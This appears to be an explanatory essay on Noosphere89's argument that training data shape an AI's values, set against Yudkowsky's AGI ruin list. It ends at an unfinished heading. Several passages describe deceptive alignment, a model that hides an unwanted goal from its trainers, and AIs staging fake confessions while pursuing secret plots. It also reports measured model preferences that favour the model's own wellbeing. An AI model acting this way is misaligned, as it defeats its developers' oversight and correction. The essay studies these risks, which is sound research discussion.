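# Noosphere89's argument that training data largely determines an AI's values

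## What Noosphere89 claims about data and values

Noosphere89 (2024), in *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"*, argues that an AI gets its values mainly from its training data, and much less from the design of the program that learns from it. If so, the people who choose or write the data can choose much of what the system will care about. Noosphere89 is the pseudonym of a commenter on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate over dangers from advanced AI. The post appeared there on 16 September 2024 and began as a comment under an older list of reasons to expect disaster.

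The dispute is about alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue what its developers or users want. Noosphere89 uses the word narrowly, for alignment to one person's values, and distinguishes it from safety because an aligned AI could still help its owner do terrible things. The post consists of replies to quoted items, some only a sentence long, so much of the reasoning about data is in the discussion below it and in other threads.

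### The list that the post answers

In *AGI ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) gave a numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities at or above the human level) to kill everyone. He set a low bar for success, counting alignment as solved if anybody survives. Five of his items matter for the argument about data.

Item 3 is that developers must get alignment right on the first try at a dangerous level of intelligence. They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but a bad enough failure with a strong one could leave nobody alive to learn from it. Items 16 and 17 concern the gap between what training rewards and the goals a system ends up with. Natural selection favored only the spread of genes, yet people do not pursue that goal and even invented contraception. Yudkowsky expects AI training to miss in the same way. He adds that developers have no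 general method for giving a system a particular goal or checking that it has it. They see its behavior, and a system with other goals might behave well to fool them.

In item 21, Yudkowsky argues that training corrects a system's wrong beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but that nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal if it produces good behavior in the cases training covers. In item 22, he argues that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which training can therefore find, while alignment has no such core. He concludes that once a system's abilities start to generalize to new situations, they will generalize further than its alignment does.

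### How a language model learns

Noosphere89's replies assume some knowledge of how developers make a large language model, which is a network with a vast number of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model processes a very large body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. The training program then applies a penalty of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the word that did come next. The penalty is 1 bit if that probability was one half and 10 bits if it was 1 in 1,024. The program repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce the total penalty. This produces a good predictor of text with no particular job. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant or agent by training it on worked examples and rewarding outputs they like.

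Most pretraining text comes from human writers. Synthetic data come from a model or a program, so a developer can decide what they contain.

The central term in the argument is "prior", which means whatever a learner brings with it before it sees any data. In humans that is the genome's contribution, and in an AI it is the architecture and the learning algorithm. The word comes from Bayesian statistics, where the odds between two hypotheses after seeing some data equal the prior odds multiplied by how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than the other. With enough data, the second factor usually outweighs the first, but if both hypotheses predict the data equally well, the prior decides. Neural networks do not literally perform Bayesian calculations, but the comparison is close enough to clarify the claim that data matter more than the prior.

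### Four claims

Noosphere89's comments run together four claims that could be true or false separately.

Noosphere89's most general claim is that in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, what a model ends up doing depends far more on its data than on the algorithm, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the network's numbers), the architecture (how its parts connect) or the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each adjustment). Noosphere89 offers this as a softer version of the engineer James Betker's observation that a model more or less is its dataset, and grants in a later comment that a learner needs some inductive bias, a leaning towards some generalizations over others, unless it merely stores its examples in a look-up table. In the same collection of comments, Noosphere89 also expects reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training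 pushes it towards whatever earned reward, to shape the models of 2026 and especially 2027 much more than it shaped earlier ones. Elsewhere Noosphere89 maintains that data still matter more than inductive bias under reinforcement learning. This stretches the meaning of "data" a little, since developers then choose the tasks and the scoring while the model itself produces the attempts it learns from.

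Replying to item 22, Noosphere89 also claimed that data, rather than the prior, shape "about 80-90%, if not more" of human values. A commenter partly agreed but argued that inborn drives and environment interact, and that both are critical to the resulting values. Noosphere89 called this a crux, meaning a point the larger disagreement depends on, and restated the split as 5–10% evolution "at best" and 85–90% data and culture.

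Noosphere89 states these percentages as beliefs, without deriving them from a measurement or saying what they are percentages of. They most likely refer to the *complexity* of human values, since another comment attributes most of that complexity to experience and little of it to the genome. On this reading, most of the information needed to specify what an adult cares about is acquired after birth.

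That could well be true even if the genome has the decisive influence on values. A commenter in a different thread made the point with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its reward function for chess, the rule that scores its results, is tiny. It gives plus one for a win, minus one for a loss and zero for a draw, while the judgments about positions that the program learns run to millions of bits. Flipping the sign of the reward would make the same program, with the same architecture and starting state, superhumanly good at losing. Noosphere89 accepted the example but thought it unrepresentative, and expects brains, and AIs that resemble them, to tolerate changes in their reward functions much better. The exchange shows that the percentage of complexity a source contributes is a poor measure of its influence, because a single bit can matter more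 than all the others.

It also matters which human values the figure covers. One commenter distinguished evolved motives from the values people learn to profess, and expected upbringing to change the professed values more. Noosphere89 rejects this distinction, arguing that socialization changes people's actual objectives rather than teaching people to fake them. Noosphere89 also doubts that all humans share much the same values. This is consistent with the rest of the argument, because if people get most of their values from experience, those with different experiences should have different values.

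Noosphere89's answer to item 22 also rests on the claim about people. Noosphere89 thinks that alignment does have a simple core, and when a commenter asked what it was, named three ingredients: what people have written about human values, future synthetic data describing the values an AI should have, and information about reward. The commenter had already granted that human writing would make a usable core, though hardly a simple one. That seems right, since the body of writing about right and wrong is enormous. But the learner can be simple if Noosphere89 is correct, because the algorithms that produce abilities would also produce values, and the detail would come from outside the learner. Yudkowsky's claim was slightly different, that there is no compact target for training to find that would make a system want the right things.

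Noosphere89's third claim is that ordinary training on human data already brings an AI "50-70% of the way towards human values at minimum". The premises are that the parts of an AI relevant to alignment come largely from its data, and that mismatches between human language and reality matter less than many people think.

Others have made related claims. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Garriga-Alonso, who previously worked at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, says a pretrained model "understands human values fairly innately now". The same article cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for the view that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining. Only Amodei's claim is about what a model is inclined to do, rather than what it understands. A critic raised this distinction with Noosphere89, arguing that learning what humans value is part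 of learning about the world and has nothing to do with whether a system tries to bring those things about. Noosphere89 answered that data strongly influence what a model aims at as well as what it knows. This answer applies the general claim about deep learning to goals without giving a separate reason to believe it holds for them.

Even if the 50–70% figure is accurate, it is an odd reassurance. One commenter asked who would want to deal with a person who agreed with them only that often about what is good, especially on big issues, and guessed that most humans agree far more than that and still fight over values on a massive scale. Noosphere89 largely accepted this as a point about safety. The figure also measures progress towards human values in general, while Noosphere89 uses "alignment" to mean alignment to one person, and text by millions of authors does not single out any one person.

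Somebody therefore has to choose the data, and Noosphere89's remaining claim is that developers can control an AI's values by doing so. Developers can add documents about values, test how a model applies them to new situations, and revise. Noosphere89's four-step plan for aligning an AI would add these documents early, during pretraining. Developers can also keep a subject such as nanotechnology out of a model's experience, which nobody can do with a human. Noosphere89 uses this claim to answer item 17, since choosing synthetic data would be a way of getting particular inner properties into a system. To answer item 3, Noosphere89 proposes testing AIs inside simulated worlds made of synthetic data, with traps for any system that tries to deceive or to gain power. Developers would still have to solve alignment, as Noosphere89 agreed when a commenter asked, but they could fail many times in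 simulation before a failure became fatal.

### How far the claims depend on one another

Noosphere89 bases the percentages for humans partly on the claim about deep learning. Noosphere89 sees large similarities between the brain and deep learning systems, and infers that a lesson about one should hold for the other. A reader who doubts the similarity can still accept the claim about deep learning without accepting the percentages for humans.

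The 50–70% figure depends on the claim about deep learning. It also assumes that people's writing reveals what they value and that a model picks up goals from text along with knowledge. The figures for humans would support it but are not strictly necessary. If culture produces most of a person's values, and much of culture is written down, then text might do something similar for a machine. But if inborn drives matter more, reading may not make up for a model's lack of them.

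Steering a model through its data requires that the claim about deep learning is true and that developers can predict which values a given body of data will produce. Full control over the data does not guarantee that they can. Steering does not depend on either set of percentages, and it might work even if ordinary human text left models far from aligned. A careless or malicious developer would have the same influence over a model's values.

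### What could correct a wrong goal

Item 21 is the most direct challenge to this argument. In it, Yudkowsky denies that anything corrects an AI's goals the way reality corrects its beliefs. Noosphere89 replies that data on values can do this by constraining the choice of utility function, the rule by which an agent ranks outcomes, because "while values aren't in physics, they are in human books and languages".

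Pretraining shows how this might work. In a story, a man might find out that his brother has been stealing from their mother. A model that predicts he will shrug gives low probability to the words that follow, which increases its loss. Training on a very large body of text corrects such mistakes about what humans value, and the resulting model has a fairly accurate picture of what people approve of and resent.

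But training penalizes bad predictions, and a system that wants what the books commend could predict them no better than one that merely knows what they commend. In that case, the systems' predictions on the data would not show which was which. Yudkowsky had this sort of case in mind when he wrote about goals that fit the training cases but diverge outside them. Noosphere89's argument therefore needs models to adopt the values they learn to predict and to carry them into new situations. Noosphere89 expects this, and credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the underlying idea, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Yudkowsky concluded that capabilities generalize further than alignment.

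A later exchange shows that the reply claims less than it first appears to. A commenter who liked it expected developers to use data on values to help an AI understand what people *mean*, so that it could follow their instructions, and doubted that giving it a full set of human values would work. Noosphere89 answered that this was "exactly correct on what I meant". On that reading, human books play a smaller role. They determine what a request means, and the AI's own goal is to carry it out. Noosphere89 proposes synthetic data as the source of that goal, saying it can train a model to follow instructions "pretty easily".

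## Evidence from trained models, human learning and evolution

Noosphere89's confidence that data can supply an AI's goals comes first from models that developers have already trained. The key observation comes from *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (jbetker, 2023), which James Betker wrote after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. He noticed that models trained on the same data ended up behaving the same way if they were large enough and trained for long enough. They learned what a dog or a cat is, and also incidental regularities such as which photographs people tend to take. Large image generators with quite different designs produced the same images, as did two different procedures, one that clears noise from a whole picture step by step and one that builds it piece by piece. Betker concluded that a model's dataset determines its behavior, "nothing else", and that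 names like ChatGPT and Claude really refer to datasets.

This is a practitioner's report without measurements, and Noosphere89 accepts only "a weaker version" of it. But we have a good mathematical reason to expect something like it. Suppose that after a certain phrase, one word follows 90% of the time in the data and another follows 10% of the time. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 incurs an average penalty of 0.47 bits. The penalty is 1 bit for a model that gives them 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.68 bits for one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01. In general, if *P* is the distribution of the data and *Q* is the model's, the average penalty is *H*(*P*) + *D*(*P*‖*Q*). The first term is the unpredictability of the data, which no model can reduce. The second measures the mismatch and reaches zero only when *Q* equals *P*. So any design flexible enough to match the data, with an optimizer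 good enough to find that match, will arrive at the same predictions.

By the same reasoning, models should converge only in the situations that the data contain. Two models can match *P* perfectly and still differ on an input unlike anything in the data, which is where Yudkowsky expects trouble. Reinforcement learning usually has no *P* to match. It rewards results, and if several strategies earn the same reward, the reward doesn't determine which one the model learns.

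### Tests of convergence

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested part of the claim on language models, using over 6,000 snapshots taken during training. They measured how a model's loss on general text relates to its loss on test questions, and changed one part of the training at a time. The relationship changed a lot when they changed the data, but hardly at all when they switched the architecture from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, a very different design that carries a running internal state through the text. In models with about 420 million parameters, switching the architecture changed the average test loss by at most 0.16, while replacing a dataset of educational web pages with either of two other datasets raised it by 0.64 to 0.87.

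This is good evidence for Noosphere89's general claim, with two reservations. First, the experiment hardly compared optimizers. Optimizer settings such as the size of each adjustment made little difference, but most runs with one of the two optimizers failed to converge and dropped out of the analysis. Second, models with matching losses may still behave differently, just as two students can get the same mark on an exam with different answers. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave this question open.

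There are some reasons to doubt Betker's claim. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that the optimizer affects what a network learns as well as how fast it learns. In one demonstration, small networks with the same initial weights learned three tasks in turn. Each task was to recognize handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in a different way. The network trained with an optimizer called Shampoo remembered the earlier tasks better than those trained with two more common optimizers, and stored what it had learned more compactly. These were toy networks trained on a sequence of tasks, whereas Betker was describing long training on one fixed dataset. But developers also train assistants in stages, so an optimizer's effect on forgetting could affect how much of what a model learns in pretraining survives post-training.

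The optimizer can also affect what a model learns from a fixed dataset. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) finds that models trained to predict financial time series, where the data contain little signal, learned different functions depending on the optimizer, even when their test errors were statistically indistinguishable. Training data may also contain little signal about how an AI should act in situations that nobody has faced.

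Other researchers look for convergence inside the models. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, as summarized in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even when one handles text and another handles images. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) supports only a limited version of this. Its language models, which had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, represented their inputs similarly but diverged in their reasoning. Their similarity on a standard measure also fell from 0.864 before training to 0.612 after it. This is awkward for Noosphere89's argument because it means that much of the resemblance came from the models' shared architecture. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also found that architecture predicted similarity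 better than the data source did, although it compared only four models and a second measure did not show the same split.

Unlike these experiments, *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured values, at least in the sense of the positions that models take on contested questions. The researchers put Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training and stopped at intervals to ask 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. Another model classed each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The worked examples in the first stage of post-training largely set the models' positions. One set of examples came from real conversations with a chatbot, and 72% of those sampled were neutral. The other set was synthetic, and 67% of those sampled were supportive. On immigration, training the smallest Llama model on the first set raised the probability of a neutral answer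 by 0.38. Training on the second set barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The makers of these datasets mostly wanted models to follow instructions, but the models also picked up values from the examples, much as Noosphere89 would predict.

The algorithm mattered more in the next stage, which trains a model to prefer some answers over others. Standard datasets changed the models' positions very little, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed the same values. Bhatia and colleagues therefore generated opposing answers to 9,453 prompts and applied three common training methods to them. When the data favored supportive answers, the shift towards support on immigration was 0.53 with DPO, 0.15 with SimPO and zero with PPO. PPO penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, and a weaker penalty allowed more movement.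 The algorithm therefore affected how far a model moved in the direction set by the data, which fits a weaker version of Betker's claim but not the claim that "nothing else" matters.

### The lesson from GPT-4

Noosphere89 also uses how well models handle moral questions to dispute an older argument about AI risk. Writers on the subject had long argued that human values are so complicated that any attempt to specify them would leave out something vital. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) recalls a classic example in which a machine told to make dinner finds no food in the fridge and cooks the family cat. OpenAI's GPT-4 did not need a specific rule against this, and Noosphere89 took it and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with feedback based on a written list of principles, as evidence that the older argument was "mostly untrue".

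Noosphere89 claims that developers can now specify what people value without drastically wrong results, which would be a big advance but not a complete solution. Noosphere89 distinguishes this claim from the argument that an AI which understands human values must be safe, and calls that a bad argument.

"Less complicated" is probably the wrong description, however. GPT-4 learned about human values from an enormous body of text, and nobody has extracted a short statement of them from it. GPT-4's performance shows that a model can learn a great deal about values when the text is available, which fits better with Noosphere89's own view that most of the complexity of values comes from data.

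Some commenters thought Noosphere89 was too confident. One complained that many people had drawn overly strong conclusions from how language models worked in 2022 and 2023. Another expected little decisive evidence until later, possibly too late. This commenter also thought an AI with pretty good values might reflect on them and turn evil. Noosphere89 answered that the data a system has received are the best single guide to how its values will change in new situations, followed by its algorithms. He described this as a fairly weak prior.

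Mazeika and colleagues provide evidence for and against this argument. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, and fitted a numerical value to each outcome. The more capable models had more similar preferences, including across model families. The researchers suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause, but they did not vary the data to check. If they are right, data produces shared values as well as shared knowledge. But few people would defend some of these values. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. A model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly. Good answers to ordinary moral questions are therefore limited evidence of what a model would choose elsewhere, and a developer who relies on human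 text may get values that nobody chose.

### Human learning

Evolutionary psychology explains the mind as a product of natural selection. Noosphere89 also thinks that the success of language models counts against a version of it in which people learn mostly through specialized mechanisms that the genome specifies in detail, and care about others because of a complicated mix of these mechanisms. Noosphere89 prefers the "universal learning machine" hypothesis that the brain is largely a general learning algorithm that gets its particular skills and concerns from experience. If so, it is less surprising that general algorithms trained on human text can handle human values.

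Noosphere89 denies that humans have a special algorithm that other animals lack, and credits their success to more computing power, more data and above all culture. Pope estimates in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that if a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. People also pass on some of what they have learned, which gives the next generation better training data. This plausibly explains how humans became so capable, but it explains less about what they want, since a billion updates could serve almost any set of drives.

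One critic of the hypothesis, who had worked on both neural networks and simulated evolution, argued that evolved predispositions shape learning itself. Animals learn to avoid a food more readily if nausea follows it by minutes or hours than if it follows at once. This makes sense for detecting poison, but a general learner should find it easier to connect events that happen together. A defender replied that the evidence had already disproved the theory of evolved modules, but acknowledged the difficulty of explaining how innate drives attach to concepts that the brain learns only later. They may do so through a mechanism like imprinting, by which a duckling learns to follow its mother, and this would give the genome an important role.

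The commenter who told Noosphere89 that drives and environment are both essential agreed that humans have the same basic brain plan as other mammals, with more computing power and much better data. But the commenter attributed the better data partly to an evolved drive to pay close attention to other people. If so, the genome helps determine what data a person gets, which makes Noosphere89's percentage split between evolution and culture hard to interpret. If the two contributions were added together, the smaller one would matter less. But in another thread, a commenter considering a figure of 4% for evolution pointed out that it might instead be a coefficient that multiplies everything else, like the sign of AlphaZero's reward.

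The percentages are also weak evidence about AI because Noosphere89 based them partly on reasoning from AI to people. Using them to support a claim about AI would count the same evidence twice.

Steering an AI through its data does not depend on Noosphere89's percentages for human values. Even if evolution fixed 90% of human values, developers might still be able to shape a model with data, because a model has no genome to counteract the training. Noosphere89 makes much the same point, saying that "at any rate" AIs will be heavily influenced by their data, and adds elsewhere that developers could replace complicated human social instincts with simpler code and data that do the same job. But even if the percentages are exactly right, a model that earns reward for finishing tasks could still acquire goals that appear in none of its training documents.

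### Evolution as a precedent

Yudkowsky treats contraception as a warning that AI training may also miss its target. Noosphere89 considers it weak evidence about AI because evolution had so little control over what people learned. Evolution could only adjust the inborn circuits that make some experiences rewarding, and each person then learned from their own experiences. It had no means of correcting rewards that went to the wrong behavior or of providing better examples. AI developers can choose the training data and decide which outputs to reward.

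AI developers can also give more frequent feedback than evolution did. Noosphere89 argued in 2024 that evolution's rewards were extremely sparse, and that sparse rewards had not produced capable AIs. That contrast is now less sharp, since developers have had great success in mathematics and programming by rewarding correct final results.

Another critic of the analogy pointed out that evolution keeps changing what it selects for, while the criterion for training an image classifier stays the same. A commenter answered that reinforcement learning can look more like evolution than like image classification. When versions of a Go program play each other, a tactic may win games early on but stop earning reward once opponents learn to counter it.

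A commenter replied to Noosphere89 with a different analogy, in which evolution corresponds to the whole field of machine learning research, which designs the training, and a single training run corresponds to what one person learns in a lifetime. People's values differ both from what would maximize their own future reward (plenty of people would refuse a drug that guaranteed endless pleasure) and from what would spread their genes. The commenter expects AIs' values to differ similarly, both from whatever scores best in training and from what their makers intended.

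Noosphere89 argues that developers can build reward functions that incorporate many human values from data. For this reason, Noosphere89 expects an AI's values to be far closer to its makers' intentions than human values are to what evolution selected for, and also fairly close to what scores well. But an AI can miss its makers' intentions in two ways. The scoring may reward the wrong thing, or it may reward the right thing and leave the AI with some other goal that happened to score well. Better reward functions mainly help with the first problem.

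The two also disagreed about how much faster developers can give feedback than evolution. The commenter treated genetic fitness as roughly the number of grandchildren someone has, which takes about 50 years to learn. Developing an AI takes about five months, so the commenter put the difference at a factor of 120, or about two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The commenter added that, because AIs think much faster than people, one might do more than a human lifetime of thinking in those months. Noosphere89 put the difference at four to five orders of magnitude or more, and argued that selection usually needs thousands of years to produce a noticeable trait in mammals. The familiar failures, such as contraception, took 10,000 to 300,000 years to appear, which is 24,000 to 720,000 times as long as five months.

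The commenter's 50 years is the time needed to evaluate the outcome of one life, while Noosphere89's figure is roughly the time selection takes to change behavior. Noosphere89's comparison seems better for judging whether a designer can correct a mistake, because a company can retrain a model much faster than evolution could respond to contraception. But the company must notice the mistake first, so faster retraining would not help with a system that behaves well until it is too powerful to correct.

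The worry that AIs will care about odd things that merely went along with reward in training does not depend on evolution. Another commenter, who also found the analogy with evolution unhelpful, thought that learning within a human lifetime was enough to make this outcome plausible.

### Sharing most human values

Even if data did give an AI most human values, the result might be terrible. The commenter who objected to the 50–70% figure would not have been satisfied with 100% if that meant matching the values people reveal by their behavior, because people often behave badly. Whole groups become obsessed with one issue and neglect things that others would think more important, and the commenter feared that targeted training on human feedback would encourage the same in AIs. Using the values people profess could be worse, because ethical systems tend to clash violently with other strong intuitions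 if someone follows them a little further than their inventors did.

Noosphere89, who distinguishes alignment from safety, agreed with much of this and added that better alignment can make things worse. Noosphere89 thinks alignment does not rule out a scenario in which human labor becomes effectively worthless, the economic reasons for not robbing or killing people disappear, and a great many people die, although the species survives. The commenter agreed with Noosphere89 that the objection was about safety, but added that aligning an AI to even one person might still be hard.

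## The plan to train on data about values, and the objections to it

Before Noosphere89 answered Yudkowsky in September 2024, two other writers had proposed aligning AI through its training data. One was Beren Millidge, whom Noosphere89 credits with the idea that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. Millidge wrote a blog post about synthetic data in May 2024, when good models had become cheap enough to run that developers could generate pretraining data with them. Developers wanted this data to improve performance, but Millidge pointed out that it would also let them control a model's whole "life experience" by including examples of good values and leaving out dangerous knowledge. Millidge expected such models to be highly skilled and very sheltered.

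Roger Dearnaley proposed a more detailed plan in *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that simple methods with a lot of data and computing power usually beat clever engineering. Dearnaley objects that models learn from human text to imitate people, including their deceit and selfishness, and that developers then try to suppress what the models have learned through post-training. Post-training can make bad behavior rare, but a suitable prompt can bring back anything the model is still able to do, so Dearnaley would replace the training text.

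In the simplest version, every character in the training data would care about the well-being of all humanity. Dearnaley rejects this because a model trained that way would not understand real people and might respond badly to them. The proposed dataset instead contains humans who behave as humans do, and AIs who always act for humanity's collective well-being. Markers show where an AI's words begin and end, and an AI narrator comments on any selfish human behavior. After training, the software running the model would let it generate only the AI's text, including anything the AI quotes people as saying, so the model could predict what a mugger is likely to say without ever acting as one.

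Dearnaley estimated that training a model like GPT-4 takes about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), and that a human-level AI might need a quadrillion, or roughly ten billion books. Paying human authors $10,000 a book to write that much would cost $100 trillion. AI models could write and check the text in about ten passes for some $40 billion at 2024 prices, while the training run itself might cost $100 billion.

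### Noosphere89's four steps

Noosphere89 described a similar but much smaller plan as "kind of a reinvention" of Dearnaley's with more automation. It has four steps:

1. Developers build fairly large datasets that record what people value in many situations.
2. They use a reward model, which scores documents by how good people would judge them, to select the best human data.
3. They train the AI on the selected data before it can conceive of deceptive alignment, which means behaving well in training because this serves other goals.
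4. They repeat the process until they have used all the training data.

A commenter asked whether the training set would contain only stories of AIs behaving ethically. Noosphere89 said no, but wanted values data to make up at least 0.1–1% of it. For a training set of 10 trillion tokens, that is 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. By Dearnaley's figures, a book is about 100,000 tokens, so the values data would fill 100,000 to a million books. Human authors would charge $1 billion to $10 billion to write them. Dearnaley's estimate for having AI write and check the data comes to about $40 per million tokens, or $400,000 to $4 million in total.

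Noosphere89 gave no derivation for the 0.1–1% figure. Dearnaley, discussing his own proposal, also suggested that 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the data might be enough to show a model how an aligned AI behaves, and thought this worth investigating. He expected more data to help, with diminishing returns, and suspected that a small set written by people might work better than a large set written badly by AI.

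The same commenter asked how the plan differed from Constitutional AI or from training on human feedback, both of which developers use in post-training. Noosphere89 answered that the values data go in while the model is still forming. The timing might matter because a model could finish pretraining with an unwanted goal and a good understanding of how developers train models. It might then give the answers developers want so that they leave its goal alone, and post-training would reward the good behavior without changing the goal. A model that learned good values first would have no unwanted goal to protect.

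### Why a small share might be enough

The plan can use so little data only if models apply what they learn about values to situations the documents don't cover. Noosphere89 expects them to, arguing that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. In reply to a commenter's question, Noosphere89 broke this into two claims. The first is that it is easier to get an AI to adopt a person's values, or to aim at whatever that person wants, than to make it capable of something like automating all AI research. The second is that alignment carries over to new situations more easily than ability carries over to new tasks. The plan depends on the second claim, because an AI might be easy to align in familiar situations and still go wrong in unfamiliar ones.

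The supporting arguments come from Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Millidge wrote it in response to a passing conjecture, in a paper on training language models, that a reward model usually generalizes better than the model it trains. Millidge thinks this is because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. For example, checking a proof is generally easier than finding one, and young children know very well what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it. A judge who is unsure can also play safe by assuming that an unfamiliar outcome is bad, while somebody trying to reach a particular outcome has to handle uncertainty in just the right way.

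Millidge also points out that developers usually make a reward model by adding a small component to a large language model, and that this works well without much effort. I would give this less weight, since most of the ability to understand the text already comes from the large model. But it fits Millidge's other main argument, that people write about values so much that models learn them mostly "for free" in pretraining.

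A critic doubted that judging a result is always easier than producing it. Confirming that 7,907 times 7,919 is 62,615,533 is quick, while finding those two factors takes much longer. But confirming that a program has no security holes, or that a new law will do more good than harm, can be very hard. A misaligned AI might hand over a million lines of code and promise that they will produce a cure for cancer, and nobody could easily check that they do nothing else. Noosphere89 replied that checking is easier in many fields, citing bosses who check their workers' output and social critics who identify real faults in a society without being able to design a better one. These examples mostly involve results that already exist, but an AI deciding what to do has to judge consequences that have not happened yet, which takes much of the same knowledge as bringing them about.

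Millidge also acknowledges that somebody still has to decide which values to instill, and that he does not fully understand how to instill them in an agent that learns partly by trial and error. He adds that a powerful model trained directly against a weaker reward model might find bad outputs that score well.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, takes the opposite view in *A central AI alignment problem*, where he calls the tendency of capabilities to generalize better than alignment one of the field's central technical challenges. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that training favors simple solutions, which helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations more than it helps "acting aligned with human values". A general method for solving problems works on many tasks, so training is likely to find it. But many different goals can produce the same good behavior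 in training, and the intended goal need not be the simplest. Millidge's arguments do not rule this out. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports some early negative results for documents about aligned behavior.

### Caring about values, and hiding other goals

Most of Millidge's arguments concern the ability to judge outcomes, which few people expect an advanced AI to lack. One commenter told Noosphere89 that basically everyone who expects capabilities to generalize further also expects the AI to understand human values well but not care about them. The commenter said that GPT-4 already had a good grasp of honesty, and that the hard part was building a powerful agent whose goals were all the right concepts and no others, in the right arrangement. Noosphere89 answers with the general claim that data shape a model's aims as well as its knowledge.

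Dearnaley agrees that knowing human values is not enough, since an AI also has to care about them more than about itself. His dataset therefore repeatedly shows AIs acting on good values instead of just describing them. This helps a lot if the model only predicts text, because when it predicts what a caring AI would do next and the software carries out that prediction, the result is the caring action. Reinforcement learning makes this less reassuring, because the rewarded action may differ from what the AI in the documents would have done.

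Noosphere89's third step also has to happen before the model can conceive of deceptive alignment. A commenter asked how anyone would measure when that is, and Noosphere89's reply gave no measure. Supplying values data very early would avoid the need to detect the moment, but a model that can barely follow a paragraph will not learn much about consent or loyalty from one. By the time it can properly understand documents about values, it can probably understand documents about deceit too. Early training would more plausibly give the model a leaning that later documents strengthen. Noosphere89 seems to mean something like this when describing the aim as getting a model into a "basin of alignment" early.

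Another critic thought the plan might make sense for a language model but not for a brain-like AI that learns mainly from reward. A reward function responds to what the AI does, whatever its motives. If developers reward an AI for confessing to plots against them, it may learn to confess to plots that never existed, or to stage and report small ones while secretly pursuing others. The critic considered poor generalization a separate problem, because developers had no solution to scheming even in the situations they already test.

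### Things that nobody knows yet

Noosphere89 wrote that synthetic data let developers control what an AI learns and values. A commenter replied that this was impossible in practice because people want AI to discover things they do not know. For example, someone who trains an AI on all of physics and chemistry, hoping to get nanotechnology, expects it to learn principles no human has worked out. Nobody can put those principles in the data or control how the AI learns them. The commenter thought a developer with full control would in effect be programming the AI by hand, which could not compete with other methods.

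Noosphere89 answered that developers could leave nanotechnology out of the training data, and that they need far less data to align a model than this objection assumes. Developers would supply examples of good values, and the model would apply those values to its discoveries. This reply seems fair, since a chemistry teacher can influence a student's ethics without knowing what the student will later discover. But it depends on alignment generalizing well, because discoveries also create choices that none of the examples cover.

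Leaving knowledge out of the training data is less promising. In another exchange, a commenter argued that an AI able to reason and learn would soon rediscover whatever its developers had left out. Noosphere89 agreed that doing so was only a stopgap against misuse.

### Errors in the data

People who write or select values data will make mistakes. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, but systematic ones do not. If reviewers consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, a model trained on their choices will learn to be confident. Yudkowsky made this point about human feedback in item 20 of his list, and a commenter applied it to Dearnaley's proposal. Using AI to help write the data would not remove the errors. The commenter added that a model might still learn the idea people were trying to convey, but that this would depend heavily on the model's inductive bias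 rather than on its data. That is awkward for Noosphere89, who thinks that data matter much more than inductive bias.

Dearnaley had hoped that several AIs could check one another. If each behaves well 99% of the time and they fail independently, a majority of three will behave well about 99.97% of the time. But AIs trained on the same flawed data will tend to fail together, which makes the majority hardly more reliable than a single AI. Dearnaley accepted this criticism, but replied that every method based on human input has the same problem, and that the first such AI only needs to be good enough to help build a better-aligned successor. The commenter answered that an AI that had learned the errors as truth would be unusually bad at finding them.

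Noosphere89 thinks there is evidence against this objection, at least when data are limited, and cites a discussion of two sets of experiments. In one, image classifiers trained on partly mislabeled pictures still did well, even when the wrong labels favored easily confused categories. A critic pointed out that the correct label was still the most common one. When a wrong label became equally common, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%.

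In the other set of experiments, OpenAI researchers trained strong models on answers from a weaker one. The critic estimated from the published charts that on language tasks the weak model was right about 60% of the time. The strong model disagreed with 10% of its correct answers, which adds 6 percentage points of error, and copied about 70% of its wrong ones, which adds another 28. The strong model was therefore wrong about 34% of the time, compared with 40% for the weak model. Other participants replied that larger models copied fewer mistakes, and that two models may get the same hard question wrong without one having copied the other. The experiments suggest that a capable model can correct some of its teacher's errors. They are less encouraging about mistakes that most people make, because the wrong answer is then the usual one in the data.

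### Artificial worlds

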